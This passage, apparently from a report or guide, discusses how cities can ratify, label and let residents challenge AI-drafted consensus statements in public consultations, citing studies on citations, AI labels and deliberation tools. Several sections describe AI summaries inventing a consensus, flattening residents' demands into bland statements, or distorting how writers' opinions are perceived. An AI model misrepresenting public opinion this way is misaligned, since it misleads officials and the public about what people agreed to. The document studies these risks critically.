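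It could even fall below 25%, since someone who wants both may not want the closure to depend on deliveries. The only way to find out is to have participants vote on the whole bargain. For example, participants voted on the peacebuilders' most popular demand, "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", as one sentence, so the agreement of at least 92% in each group applies to the two parts together.

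### Making the wording clear

A vote on a vague sentence can leave people arguing about what they approved. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and the question left doubt about what a "yes" would have required. Canada's Clarity Act now lets the House of Commons decide whether such a question is clear before a referendum.

A city might hope that vagueness will at least bring people together. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this effect in four Polis conversations and in the data from the Habermas Machine. They had a model play raters with different backgrounds and judge whether each proposal allowed each of a set of specific cases. If x is the average share who say that a proposal allows a case, the disagreement is:

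disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. A proposal's ambiguity is the average over all the cases.

In the Polis conversations, vaguer statements didn't get more support across opposing groups. In the Habermas Machine data, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, while the number of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness apparently weakened support without winning over opponents. This evidence is tentative because the raters were simulated, and their scores on 20 university speech policies had a correlation of 0.48 with real people's scores. The researchers also didn't adjust for factors such as statement length. Based on their experience with the peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues warned that bland statements find agreement more easily than specific ones.

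The city can run the same test with real people before the vote. It could ask 20 residents whether "Close the street to everything except buses, but allow morning deliveries" lets a van unload at 11:30. If 12 say yes, the disagreement score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96, and the sentence should specify a time. If the city changes "morning deliveries" to "deliveries before ten" and only one of the 20 then says yes, the score falls to 0.19. Other cases, such as a taxi for a wheelchair user or a courier on a bicycle, may require further changes.

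### A procedure for ratification

The city can then hold the vote in seven steps.

The text should be final before the vote, and everything the city will publish as agreed has to be on the ballot, including any introduction and reasons. A bilingual reader should compare the language versions, and the record should then hold the exact text of each. Voters should also know that a model drafted the text, as participants did with the Habermas Machine.

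**2. The ballot should include alternatives written by people.** If residents see only the model's statement, they may approve it as better than nothing, so they should also see at least one resident's proposal and the option of leaving the street as it is. The city shouldn't let a model choose all the alternatives, because the model could choose weak ones.

**3. Residents should be able to reject every statement.** Asking which of two statements people prefer, as in the test against human mediators, will produce a winner even if everyone dislikes both. For each statement, the ballot should offer "accept", "reject", "accept only with a change" and "no opinion", with space to write the change. The city should not count "accept only with a change" as acceptance.

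**4. It helps to ask for a ranking too.** All five of the peacebuilders' demands had at least 90% agreement, so it was hard to tell participants' priorities from agreement alone. Participants also ranked the demands, with a first place worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. The ceasefire and hostage demand averaged 0.88 points, and none of the other four scored more than 0.33.

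**5. The city should decide who can vote and what counts as success.** To make a claim about all its residents, rather than just the 200 who commented, it needs a random sample of residents or a vote open to all of them with a high turnout. It should set the threshold for success before it sees any results.

**6. A report of the vote should include turnout and results by group.** If 120 of the 200 people invited vote and 84 accept the bargain, that is 70% of voters but only 42% of those invited. True support could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on what the 80 who didn't vote think. If 72 of the 90 voters who live elsewhere accept the bargain but only 12 of the 30 who live on the street do, the overall figure of 70% doesn't show that most voters who would live with the closure voted against this version of it.

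Konya and colleagues ranked the peacebuilders' statements by the lowest agreement in any group, which is 40% here. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one unnoticed. They published only the lowest figure, partly because someone could use each side's results to cause further division. A city may need to do the same if a group is so small that its results would reveal how individuals voted.

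**7. Any edit that changes the meaning needs a new vote.** Changing "before ten" to "before nine" needs one even if the council's lawyers recommend the change, but correcting a spelling mistake does not. If a full vote is impractical, the city can ask a random sample of the original voters, or publish the approved and edited texts side by side and explain that the vote covers only the approved one.

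This last step is easy to miss when a process has several rounds. Camden Council in London ran a four-phase trial between September 2025 and March 2026. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, over 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them discussed the subject in depth. The organisers then asked residents across the borough about the resulting ideas before the smaller group reached its final conclusions. Going back to the wider public is a good design, but if the smaller group changes an idea afterwards, the earlier responses don't cover the new version.

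For the bus-only street, the published result could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "Close the street to everything except buses, but allow deliveries before ten." |
| Origin | A model joined points from different residents, one of whom wrote "Let the vans in before ten." |
| Label | Merged, voted on |
| Votes | 84 accept, 20 reject, 10 accept only with a change, 6 no opinion |
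| Turnout | 120 of the 200 residents who commented |
| By group | 12 of 30 voters who live on the street accept, and 72 of 90 who live elsewhere |
| Alternatives | 58 accept a resident's proposal for a closure with no deliveries. 37 accept leaving the street as it is. |
| Edits since the vote | None |

### What a "yes" means

A resident who votes "accept" has agreed to that wording, on that date, given the alternatives on offer. The vote doesn't make the resident an author of the statement. "Residents proposed allowing deliveries before ten" describes only the person who wrote that comment. The others are accurately described by "84 residents accepted a proposal drafted by a model."

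People can also agree for different reasons. One may want faster buses and another less noise, so a summary can't add "because they want cleaner air" to the result unless that reason was on the ballot. A participant may also endorse a group statement as the outcome of a fair process while disagreeing with part of it, as Tessler and colleagues point out. To find out, the city can ask residents whether the statement matches their own view and, separately, whether they would accept it as a decision.

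Approval doesn't guarantee that a text represents someone well, either. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. A model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected what they thought. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases.

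Readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers more extreme and more confident when reading the AI versions. Perceived extremeness rose by a modest 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, but most writers had said they wouldn't want such a shift. In a follow-up, warning writers about such effects didn't lead them to edit more or to choose their own text more often.

These were personal opinions, not group statements, but a ballot could easily have the same problem. If few residents ask for changes, that is only weak evidence that the wording reflects their views. It would help to have residents write down their own positions before they see the draft, so the city can compare the two.

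Support also does not measure quality. In an experiment described in *Agora* (2026), students used one of two versions of a tool to write consensus statements. Predicted support was about 70% to 75% for both groups' statements, but one group's scored lower for quality. The support was only predicted, but real voters could also approve a badly drafted or overly expensive proposal. The council still has to judge whether the bargain would work.

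The 80 residents who didn't vote haven't agreed to anything. They may be content, busy or unaware that the vote took place. "Of the 120 residents who voted, 84 accepted the bargain" is therefore more accurate than "Residents support the bargain", which would include the nonvoters.

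## Showing the labels to readers and letting participants correct them

A label doesn't help a councillor who doesn't notice it, or who takes "merged, voted on" to mean that residents wrote the proposal. The city has to decide where to put its labels, how to word them and what residents can do about a wrong one. Most experiments on these choices studied web search, chatbots and news, so the city should also test its own page.

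### Designs in use

The least specific design is a general notice, such as Talk London's *AI public disclosure statement*. According to the notice, staff remove names and contact details before an AI tool receives any answers, and continue to do their own analysis alongside the tool's. This is useful to someone deciding whether to respond, but it doesn't help a reader of the finished report, because it applies equally to every sentence. The notice also leaves unclear whether a model writes any of the text, since AI may help to "summarise" responses but the tools will only sort them into themes that analysts have defined.

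Citations are more specific. In Jigsaw's Sensemaker, readers hover over a citation to see the original statement. The dashboard that Bertaglia and colleagues built for the Digital Fairness Act prints a sample quote on each topic's card, so readers can see it without hovering. Selecting a topic shows the source paragraphs with the quotes beside them. A side panel lists the model's name, its settings and the time of the run.

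The dashboard also shows topics from a predefined list on blue cards and topics the model added on orange ones. The model assigned both kinds, and both are backed by quotes from the public, but a reader could easily assume that the blue topics came from the public and the orange ones from the model. Colours like these need a brief explanation. Quotes need a warning too if they have neither an exact nor a near match in the source, as was the case for nearly 190 of them (0.9%).

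A third design puts different kinds of text in separate panels. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website of the same name for reading AI legislation, with separate views for a bill's full text, a summary and the reader's own draft amendments. A city could similarly put votes in one panel and model-written text in another.

Panels, colours and hover boxes disappear when someone copies a sentence into a briefing, so the most important part of the label should be in the sentence itself. "A model combined several residents' comments into this proposal" is clearer than "The model suggests that residents want deliveries before ten", because "suggests" could mean that the model recommends the idea or that the evidence for it is weak.

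### Whether readers open citations

Most readers don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Checking meant hovering over a number to see a web address, so even fewer will have read the source.

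People may not check references even when asked to assess accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students answers from nine AI systems and asked them to judge the answers' accuracy. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system, though their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. They hovered more often than they clicked, which is a good reason to put the participant's comment in the hover box.

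In the study closest to public decision-making, 24 participants aged 18 to 24 used AI-Voyager to read two bills. Gaikwad and colleagues found that citations made the answers seem trustworthy but rarely led people to check them. One participant described citations as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then said, "I have not checked the sources here."

Citations can still expose errors if enough people read the page. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of opening any given citation, and one citation is wrong. The chance that at least one of n readers opens it is:

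1 − 0.9ⁿ

The probability is 65% for 10 readers and over 99% for 50. Real readers probably open the same few citations near the top, so the true figures will be lower. The reader also has to recognise the mistake and have somewhere to report it.

### Trust that citations haven't earned

In the chatbot experiment, Ding and colleagues gave some participants relevant citations and others links taken at random from earlier questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Checking seems to remove the undeserved trust that random citations create, but few people check.

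A much larger experiment on web search had a similar result. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, on subjects such as gun control and healthcare. Reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid, broken or invented. The effect was statistically significant on only three of the nine topics. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they did prompt some extra scrutiny.

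Li and Aral also tested colours showing the model's confidence in each passage. The colours lowered trust, even when they marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. A general explanation of how the AI worked did not change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. A notice listing a city's safeguards could likewise reassure the people least able to judge them.

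Gaikwad and colleagues recommend showing the cited passage beside each claim to make checking easier. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested a related design on medical records, linking phrases in a summary to their source passages. With the links, readers answered questions about the records faster, and were correct much more often when the summary contained errors. Exact quotations also help because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the reader only has to check that the context hasn't changed their meaning. A city can't print every comment beside its summary, but it can print the comments behind the sentences that report agreement or objections.

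### What labels of AI authorship do to belief

A label can lower people's opinion of a text without changing its effect on them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults rated a text about a policy as less accurate when it had an AI label. They were also less interested in the policy, but their support for it didn't change significantly. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the shift didn't differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI, messages labeled as written by a human expert, and messages with no label.

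Neither study used a consultation summary, but together they suggest that an "AI-generated" label could make a councillor doubt an accurate vote count, yet do little to weaken the influence of a bargain that no participant proposed.

AI labels reduce trust partly because readers assume that AI wrote the whole text. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a study in which this assumption made readers trust even true headlines less. A label should therefore describe what the model did, such as translating a comment, joining two comments or estimating a vote. Even an accurate label may reduce trust somewhat. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use had this effect.

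When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If the city labels only the doubtful sentences and a checker misses an invented reason, the missing label could make that reason look approved. The city should therefore also label the sentences that residents wrote or voted on.

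Those labels can mislead too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labeling AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Similarly, the label "a resident's exact words" could lead readers to believe that vans block the buses every morning, when it confirms only that a resident wrote that.

Readers also disagree about how much detail they want. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust. Both disclosures led people to check sources more often, especially the detailed one. About two thirds preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of the others wanted one line with more detail available on request. One line beside each sentence of a summary, with the full record a click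 away, would suit most of them. The study was small, though, and it tested news articles rather than summaries of public input.

The city shouldn't judge its labels by whether they raise or lower trust overall. Their purpose is to help readers tell sentences apart. The city could show a labelled page to 50 people and an unlabelled one to another 50, then ask of each sentence whether residents had voted for it. The useful measure is:

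gap = share who say yes when residents did − share who say yes when they didn't

Suppose that without labels, 80% of readers say residents approved a proposal that they did approve, and 70% say the same of a proposal residents never saw, a gap of 10 points. If labels change these figures to 85% and 20%, the gap grows to 65 points and the labels work. If the figures instead fall to 60% and 50%, the gap is still 10 points and the labels have only made readers more suspicious of both proposals.

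### The bus-only street with and without labels

Here is how the city's summary might read without labels:

> Residents want a bus-only street that still allows deliveries before ten. Vans block the buses every morning, although shopkeepers worry about losing trade. Most residents would also support trying the closure for six months.

This version implies that all 200 residents accepted the proposal, when only 84 did. It also presents one resident's complaint as fact, generalizes from two shopkeepers to all shopkeepers, and ends by presenting an uncorrected prediction as public opinion. A busy councillor might still prefer it because it reads well.

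The labelled version uses plain words, while the record keeps the short labels such as "merged, voted on":

| Summary | Where it came from | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 120 residents who voted, 84 accepted this proposal: "Close the street to everything except buses, but allow deliveries before ten." | A model wrote the proposal by joining points from different residents. | 84 accepted it, 20 rejected it, 10 would accept it only with a change and 6 had no opinion. Of the 30 voters who live on the street, 12 accepted it. |
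| One resident wrote, "Vans block the buses every morning." | The resident's exact words | One resident wrote this. Nobody voted on it. |
| Two shopkeepers thought they might lose trade. | Staff reworded two comments: "I'd probably lose some trade" and "takings may dip at first." | Two residents wrote this. Nobody voted on it. |
| A model estimated that about 90 of the 200 residents would agree to a six-month trial, though anywhere from 57 to 111 is plausible. | The idea came from a model. So did the estimate, which staff corrected using real votes. | Nobody has voted on this. |

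A short note goes above the table:

> A language model sorted the 200 comments and drafted this page. Staff checked every sentence against the comments. You can select any sentence to read the comments it is based on. If we have misrepresented your comment or left it out, you can tell us within 14 days online, by phone or by post, quoting the number on your receipt. The council will not decide until we have answered every challenge.

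The labelled page is much longer, but a councillor who reads only the first column still learns who accepted the proposal and that a model estimated support for the trial.

### Would a misleading display work just as well?

A more ambitious display puts people's experiences beside the result. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested one in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) with 181 Americans who voted on three workplace policies, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers randomly assigned about half to first have a long spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views, and about half to see the display.

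The display shows each interviewee as a small figure, placed from left to right by how strongly a model predicts they support the policy. A dashed line marks the average. Participants explored at least three profiles, which included recordings of the interviewees' voices. Every participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote, because the researchers wanted to know whether people would accept losing.

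The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. It had smaller and less certain effects on willingness to abide by the decision (0.34) and on the feeling that one's input had mattered (0.29). Support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change.

These effects are for people who hadn't been through the interview. For those who had, the estimated effect on trust was 0.53 lower, at only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. Consultation participants have also contributed their views, so they may resemble this group more closely. The comparison also made it easy for the display to look effective, because people without it saw little more than the decision.

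The display misled participants about the balance of opinion. To make each loss believable, the researchers chose which profiles a participant saw so that the average matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. The people and their voices were real, but the two crowds can't both have been representative of the same interviewees. Trust rose despite this, though some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real. One was reassured by hearing their own recording, which showed that the profiles were genuine but not that the balance was accurate.

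A slanted display can therefore probably increase perceived legitimacy. The experiment can't show whether it does so as much as an honest one, because nobody was randomly assigned to see the true balance. A follow-up could show half the participants all the profiles and the other half a slanted selection. If trust rose equally in both groups, trust would be a poor measure of whether a display is honest. Until someone runs that test, a city that displays participants' profiles should include every participant, or a random sample, and publish how it chose them.

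The figures' positions were also predictions, not votes. When the researchers compared them with participants' votes, the model picked the right side 82% of the time. The display has a "Disagree with prediction?" button that lets people correct their own position, and a consultation summary needs a similar feature.

### Finding and challenging a sentence

A resident should be able to enter the number on their receipt and see every sentence that cites their comment, or a message that none does. A private number lets residents check without revealing their names to other readers.

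Zaghouani proposes a procedure for challenging a sentence during an online deliberation:

1. A participant flags a clause and explains the problem in up to 100 words. Each person has three challenges per round, and people from underrepresented groups have more.
2. The system generates two or three alternative wordings.
3. The participant gets an answer within four hours if possible, and a human facilitator handles anything unresolved.
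4. Facilitators can veto any output if they give a written reason. If enough participants object, for example 20% of those active, the group has to reconsider.
5. The system logs every challenge and its outcome.

In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them argue for disability access. The draft summary mentions "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that the draft leaves out their main point, a requirement for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new versions of the clause, the participant picks one, and the log records the change. A facilitator can review the change but doesn't have to.

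The procedure is untested, but the example shows why individual challenges matter, because 12 people could never reach the 40 needed to force the whole group to reconsider. Their extra allowance is modest, however. If p is a group's share of participants, each member gets:

3 + 2 × (1 − p)

For 12 people out of 200, this is 4.88, or about five challenges instead of three.

The four-hour target could be hard to meet. If 200 people each submitted three challenges in a round, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, so 25 people would have to work the full four hours. Few consultations would attract that many challenges, and a city can allow days instead of hours, provided it answers them all before the council decides.

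Letting one person choose new wording for a clause about the whole group is also risky. The model wrote the alternatives, so the new clause needs its own label, and earlier votes don't cover it. Zaghouani's process ends with a vote by the full group, which would solve this as long as everyone sees the final text.

Zaghouani also outlines an experiment that could show whether challenges help. About 750 people would deliberate under five arrangements, one of which would give them no way to challenge the text. The experiment would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000.

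### What a participant can correct

Qualitative researchers have a similar practice called member checking, in which they show interviewees a transcript or an interpretation and ask whether it is accurate. This is a good way to find out that a researcher misunderstood someone. But interviewees may not reply, may be reluctant to contradict the researcher or may have changed their minds. Each interviewee can also confirm only what they meant, not what the others think.

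If a resident objects that a paraphrase in a city's summary misrepresents their comment, the city should normally accept the correction or replace the paraphrase with the resident's exact words. If the resident has changed their mind, the city should record the new view as a separate, dated contribution. A challenge to a claim about the whole group needs evidence from the comments or votes. The city could also ask everyone who took part how well the summary represents their own opinion, a question borrowed from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* The city shouldn't count silence as approval, because people who don't reply may never have read the summary.

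Someone who didn't write the summary should decide each challenge, and appeals should go to a person outside the team. The city should publish the results in a log, without names:

| Challenge | Decision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "You cite my comment, 'Let the vans in before ten,' under the proposal. I don't want the street closed at all." | Accepted after two days | Staff added a note beside the citation that this resident opposes the closure. The proposal that residents voted on stays the same. |
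| "You counted my letter with the campaign and left out what I added about my wheelchair." | Accepted after four days | New sentence: "One resident asked the city to let taxis drop off wheelchair users." |
| "Delete the 84 votes for the proposal. Everyone I know is against it." | Refused after one day, and again on appeal | None. The vote record confirms the number. |

Zaghouani warns that transparency can become performative if an institution offers features like these but doesn't respond to what people tell it. A log makes this easier to detect, because anyone can count how many challenges led to a change and read the reasons for refusals. The log leaves out people who gave up before submitting a challenge, so the city should also ask participants afterwards whether they tried to correct something and whether anyone dealt with it.

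## Judging whether a published consensus has earned its authority

Residents can challenge a sentence only if they notice something wrong with it, and an invented consensus is easy to miss because it sounds agreeable, as in "Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed." If the council closes the street and cites this sentence, it claims an authority that residents never gave it.

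The argument against publishing such a sentence has four steps:

1. Public agreement gives a decision authority because people actually gave it.
2. A fluent summary can look like agreement when nobody has agreed to anything.
3. Officials and citizens then rely on the summary.
4. People who disagree appear isolated, and may stop objecting.

### What agreement adds to a decision

*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who holds that democratic legitimacy comes from "popular authorisation" and not from how good the decisions are. On this view, the bargain over deliveries could be the best plan for the street and still lack the authority of public agreement.

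A decision can have authority even when people disagree with it. An elected council, for example, can close a street that 40 of 100 voters want to keep open. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when it goes against them. Fulay and colleagues cite research suggesting that this depends more on whether the process seems fair than on the result. A council can therefore act legitimately while acknowledging the 40 votes against, and inventing a consensus would put its credibility at risk unnecessarily.

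Endorsing a statement also doesn't authorise a decision. Someone who endorses a statement in a research trial has approved its wording, but hasn't given a council permission to do anything. People need to know what the organiser plans to do with their votes.

### How a summary can look like agreement

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compares six statements that Claude wrote to win consensus in Bowling Green with the ten comments from residents that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. One of Claude's statements is "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." In one of the comments, a resident complained that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots"; 143 people agreed and 4 disagreed. Another comment, which 509 people supported and 23 opposed, proposed stopping officials from voting on projects they have a connection to.

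The residents mostly wanted local government to act, while Claude's statements often began with what "we" should do. Connor traces the difference to Claude's use of its own earlier summary, which listed topics people agreed on but left out the views they shared.

These are six statements from an old model, and no resident voted on them. They might well have won large majorities, but a council that published them as the town's consensus would have replaced a demand for cleaner decision-making with a call for mutual understanding. Strong support for a bland statement doesn't show that it was what people most wanted to say.

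### Whether a reported majority changes minds

The evidence that people rely on such summaries is mixed. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary had attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. However, the experiment tested summaries that took a side, not summaries reporting that most people had already agreed.

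*Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* reports an experiment in which a diverse national sample was randomly given different polling figures for public support for three policies. Low figures reduced people's own support, but high figures didn't increase it. If the same is true of consultations, a false claim that residents back closing the street to cars would persuade few people to support the closure. A false claim that hardly anyone wants to keep the street open to cars could do more harm, by weakening support for that option.

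Other results suggest that people don't simply follow a majority. Hartman and Ragozzino (2014), in *The Influence of Public Opinion Polls on Issue Preferences*, found that strong partisans moved towards the majority in their own party, but Americans didn't move towards the national majority. Arnesen, in *The problem of feedback loops*, draws on a study of attitudes to Syrian refugees and measles vaccination, and concludes that fears of polls making majorities ever larger may be unwarranted.

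An experiment on free trade, described by the political science site Good Authority, helps explain the differences. Learning the majority view had the most effect when people had no settled opinion and didn't know what others thought, and when the issue wasn't highly partisan. A street closure could easily meet all three conditions, so a false majority may have more influence in a local consultation than in a national argument about immigration.

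The slanted display that Fulay and colleagues tested didn't measurably change average support for the policies, but it may still have changed individual opinions. Each side saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with it, so if both sides moved towards the crowd, the shifts could have cancelled out in the average. People who saw the display reported changing their minds more (by 0.32 standard deviations), though this result was uncertain.

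None of these experiments tested councillors. A councillor can rely on a false consensus just by believing that residents agree, without changing their own opinion.

The evidence that dissenters feel isolated is less direct. Enríquez and colleagues describe how like-minded communities use peer pressure to punish people for unusual views. They also cite research in which accurate pictures of public opinion increased agreement across party lines and made people more willing to act together. A false picture could plausibly do the reverse and leave objectors thinking they have no allies, but research on accurate pictures can't confirm this. A fabricated consensus is objectionable even if it changes no one's mind, because it misreports what people did.

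### Does it matter whether AI found the agreement or wrote it?

Enríquez and colleagues favour AI that finds agreement among positions people have written over AI that generates consensus statements. They argue that finding agreement helps people see what they share, while generating a statement risks replacing their deliberation. Even if everyone accepts the generated text, they may have missed the learning that makes agreement valuable and helps make it binding.

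Discovery and construction are hard to separate in practice. Konya and colleagues' project on guidelines for AI assistants is cited as an example of discovery, but it also had GPT-4 write the clauses that people voted on.

Agreement found among statements that participants wrote and voted on can also mislead. Connor reports that Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, tried Polis. The software identified consensus statements, but he could see "no substantive connections" between them. His association stopped using Polis, partly for this reason and partly over data protection. Each statement may have had real support, but together they didn't form a position the association could present to anyone.

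The distinction weakens further once people vote. A model drafted "Close the street to everything except buses, but allow deliveries before ten", and 84 of 120 voters accepted it. Suppose a resident wrote "Close the street and plant trees down the middle", and nobody voted on it. The model's sentence has a much better claim to collective support, so authority does not depend on who found or wrote the words.

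Authorship still matters because whoever writes the options can settle a good deal before anyone votes. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a model generated the discussion questions for the Habermas Machine experiments from examples its designers had written. One example was whether it would be good to "further increase" corporate taxes, which can imply that they have already gone up a lot. The designers also removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the machine would work equally well with questions participants chose.

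Voting on a statement also doesn't give people the learning that Enríquez and colleagues value, since someone can approve a sentence in ten seconds without hearing from a shopkeeper or a bus passenger. But their safeguards include having people validate generated content and offering several options instead of one, so people could still properly consider a generated statement. The distinction is most useful for identifying what can go wrong before the vote, and it doesn't help much in judging what the vote is worth.

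### Critics of consensus and their opponents

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as something every discussion has to produce. The process ends with a winning statement, so a group can't conclude that its members want incompatible things. Habermas himself has called consensus "unattainable", according to Palomo Hernández. People who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any decision should stay open to challenge.

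Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but warns that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), adds that people may examine a statement less critically because they think a machine is neutral. He also notes that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other.

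Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the process "deliberation without citizens". The software calculates what participants are likely to find acceptable. Participants never answer one another, so when their positions change, it isn't because a fellow citizen has persuaded them.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* defends the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, refine, and approve or reject, and suggests that a human facilitator could edit the drafts first. A statement could also record a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This is a good answer to the complaint about forced agreement, provided the organiser allows such statements and lets voters reject every statement. The experiments ended with a choice between two group statements, so they don't show how often people would have rejected both.

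Defenders can add that people construct summaries too. Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed some of the European Citizens' Panels, in which facilitators summarised and categorised what participants said. The organisers then pooled the groups' proposals and constructed the list for the final vote. Oleart and Palomo Hernández accept that the biases of facilitators and translators can affect the outcome. If constructing the text by itself destroyed its authority, neither these panels nor most consultation reports would have any. One difference is that participants can ask a facilitator in the room why two proposals became one, whereas with a model they need a log that someone has kept.

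Informed endorsement can therefore give a text authority no matter who drafted it. Voters in a referendum rarely write the question, and union members vote on contracts that other people negotiated. Voters need to know where the text came from, understand it, see real alternatives and be able to refuse. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would still object, because they oppose small citizen panels in general for bypassing parties, unions and social movements. Labels and ballot design won't resolve that objection, which is about who should have power.

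The defenders use the term "meta-consensus" for cases where people accept an outcome because the process was fair, even if some disagree with its content. A city that finds this should publish "most voters accept this as the outcome" rather than "most voters agree".

### How people judge AI's part in the process

Whether people trust the process is a separate question from whether it deserves trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, and the researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. When a task was attributed to AI, people were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. The drops were small, about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality.

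In an exploratory comparison, people disliked giving AI tasks such as summarising content and aggregating opinions, but didn't mind it checking facts. This is awkward for consultations, which mainly want AI for summarising.

The respondents had only read descriptions. People who used the Habermas Machine tended to prefer its statements to a human mediator's, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may become more supportive with experience. But people have to decide whether to take part before they have that experience.

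People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no such reluctance, so using AI could change who takes part. This matters most when the consultation is about AI. Suppose 40% of the public distrust AI, and 30% of that group support adopting it faster, compared with 70% of everyone else. Overall support is 54% (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70). If half of the distrustful people stay away because a model will read their answers, support among those who respond rises to 60%, so even an accurate summary of the responses would overstate public support.

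High trust doesn't prove that a process was fair either. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an interview with an AI made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, even though the researchers had arranged for every decision to go against the participant whatever they said. One participant said that if a proposal passed, the organisers must have listened, but if it failed, the participant wouldn't feel heard. A city should ask people whether they trust its process, but it can't use their answers as evidence that the summary is right.

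### Canada's AI consultation

The criticism of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy shows why it helps to separate faults in collecting opinions from faults in summarising them. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, writing in BetaKit, found both kinds of fault. The government allowed 30 days for responses and appointed a task force of 28 experts. Over 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey. Some signatories later organised their own "People's Consultation on AI".

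| Fault | Stage | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| People had only 30 days to respond. | Recruitment | Reopen the consultation |
| Critics wanted a more equitable task force. | Recruitment | Appoint different members and hear from them |
| Many questions required specialised knowledge. | Questions | Rewrite them and ask again |
| Respondents couldn't keep their answers away from the models. | Consent | Offer a choice before people respond |
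| The government didn't explain its prompts, criteria or human checks in enough detail for outsiders to assess them. | Summarising | Publish them |
| The report contained conflicting recommendations but didn't show how common each was. | Summarising | Count the existing answers |
| Readers couldn't tell which passages a model had written. | Summarising | Label them |

The government can correct most of the summarising faults using the answers and records it already has, but correcting the others requires going back to the public. Even an excellent summary would not have changed the fact that the consultation was rushed, and a year of open meetings could still have been summarised misleadingly.

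Attard-Frost concludes that the report flattens political complexity into a "false consensus". This is only partly fair, because the report included both calls for strong regulation and calls to streamline it. The larger problem is that readers couldn't tell how many people were on each side. Another is that critics of AI tended to have lower coverage in the two summaries Mahajan audited.

The government received over 11,000 submissions and about 64,400 answers to 26 survey questions, an average of roughly 2,500 answers per question. A correct count of the answers to one question would support a claim about the people who answered it, but not about all 11,000 submissions, and certainly not about Canadians as a whole.

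### What an organiser may say

Four common wordings make increasingly strong claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The model proposes" | A log of the model run, with the prompt and the contributions it received | Whether anyone agrees |
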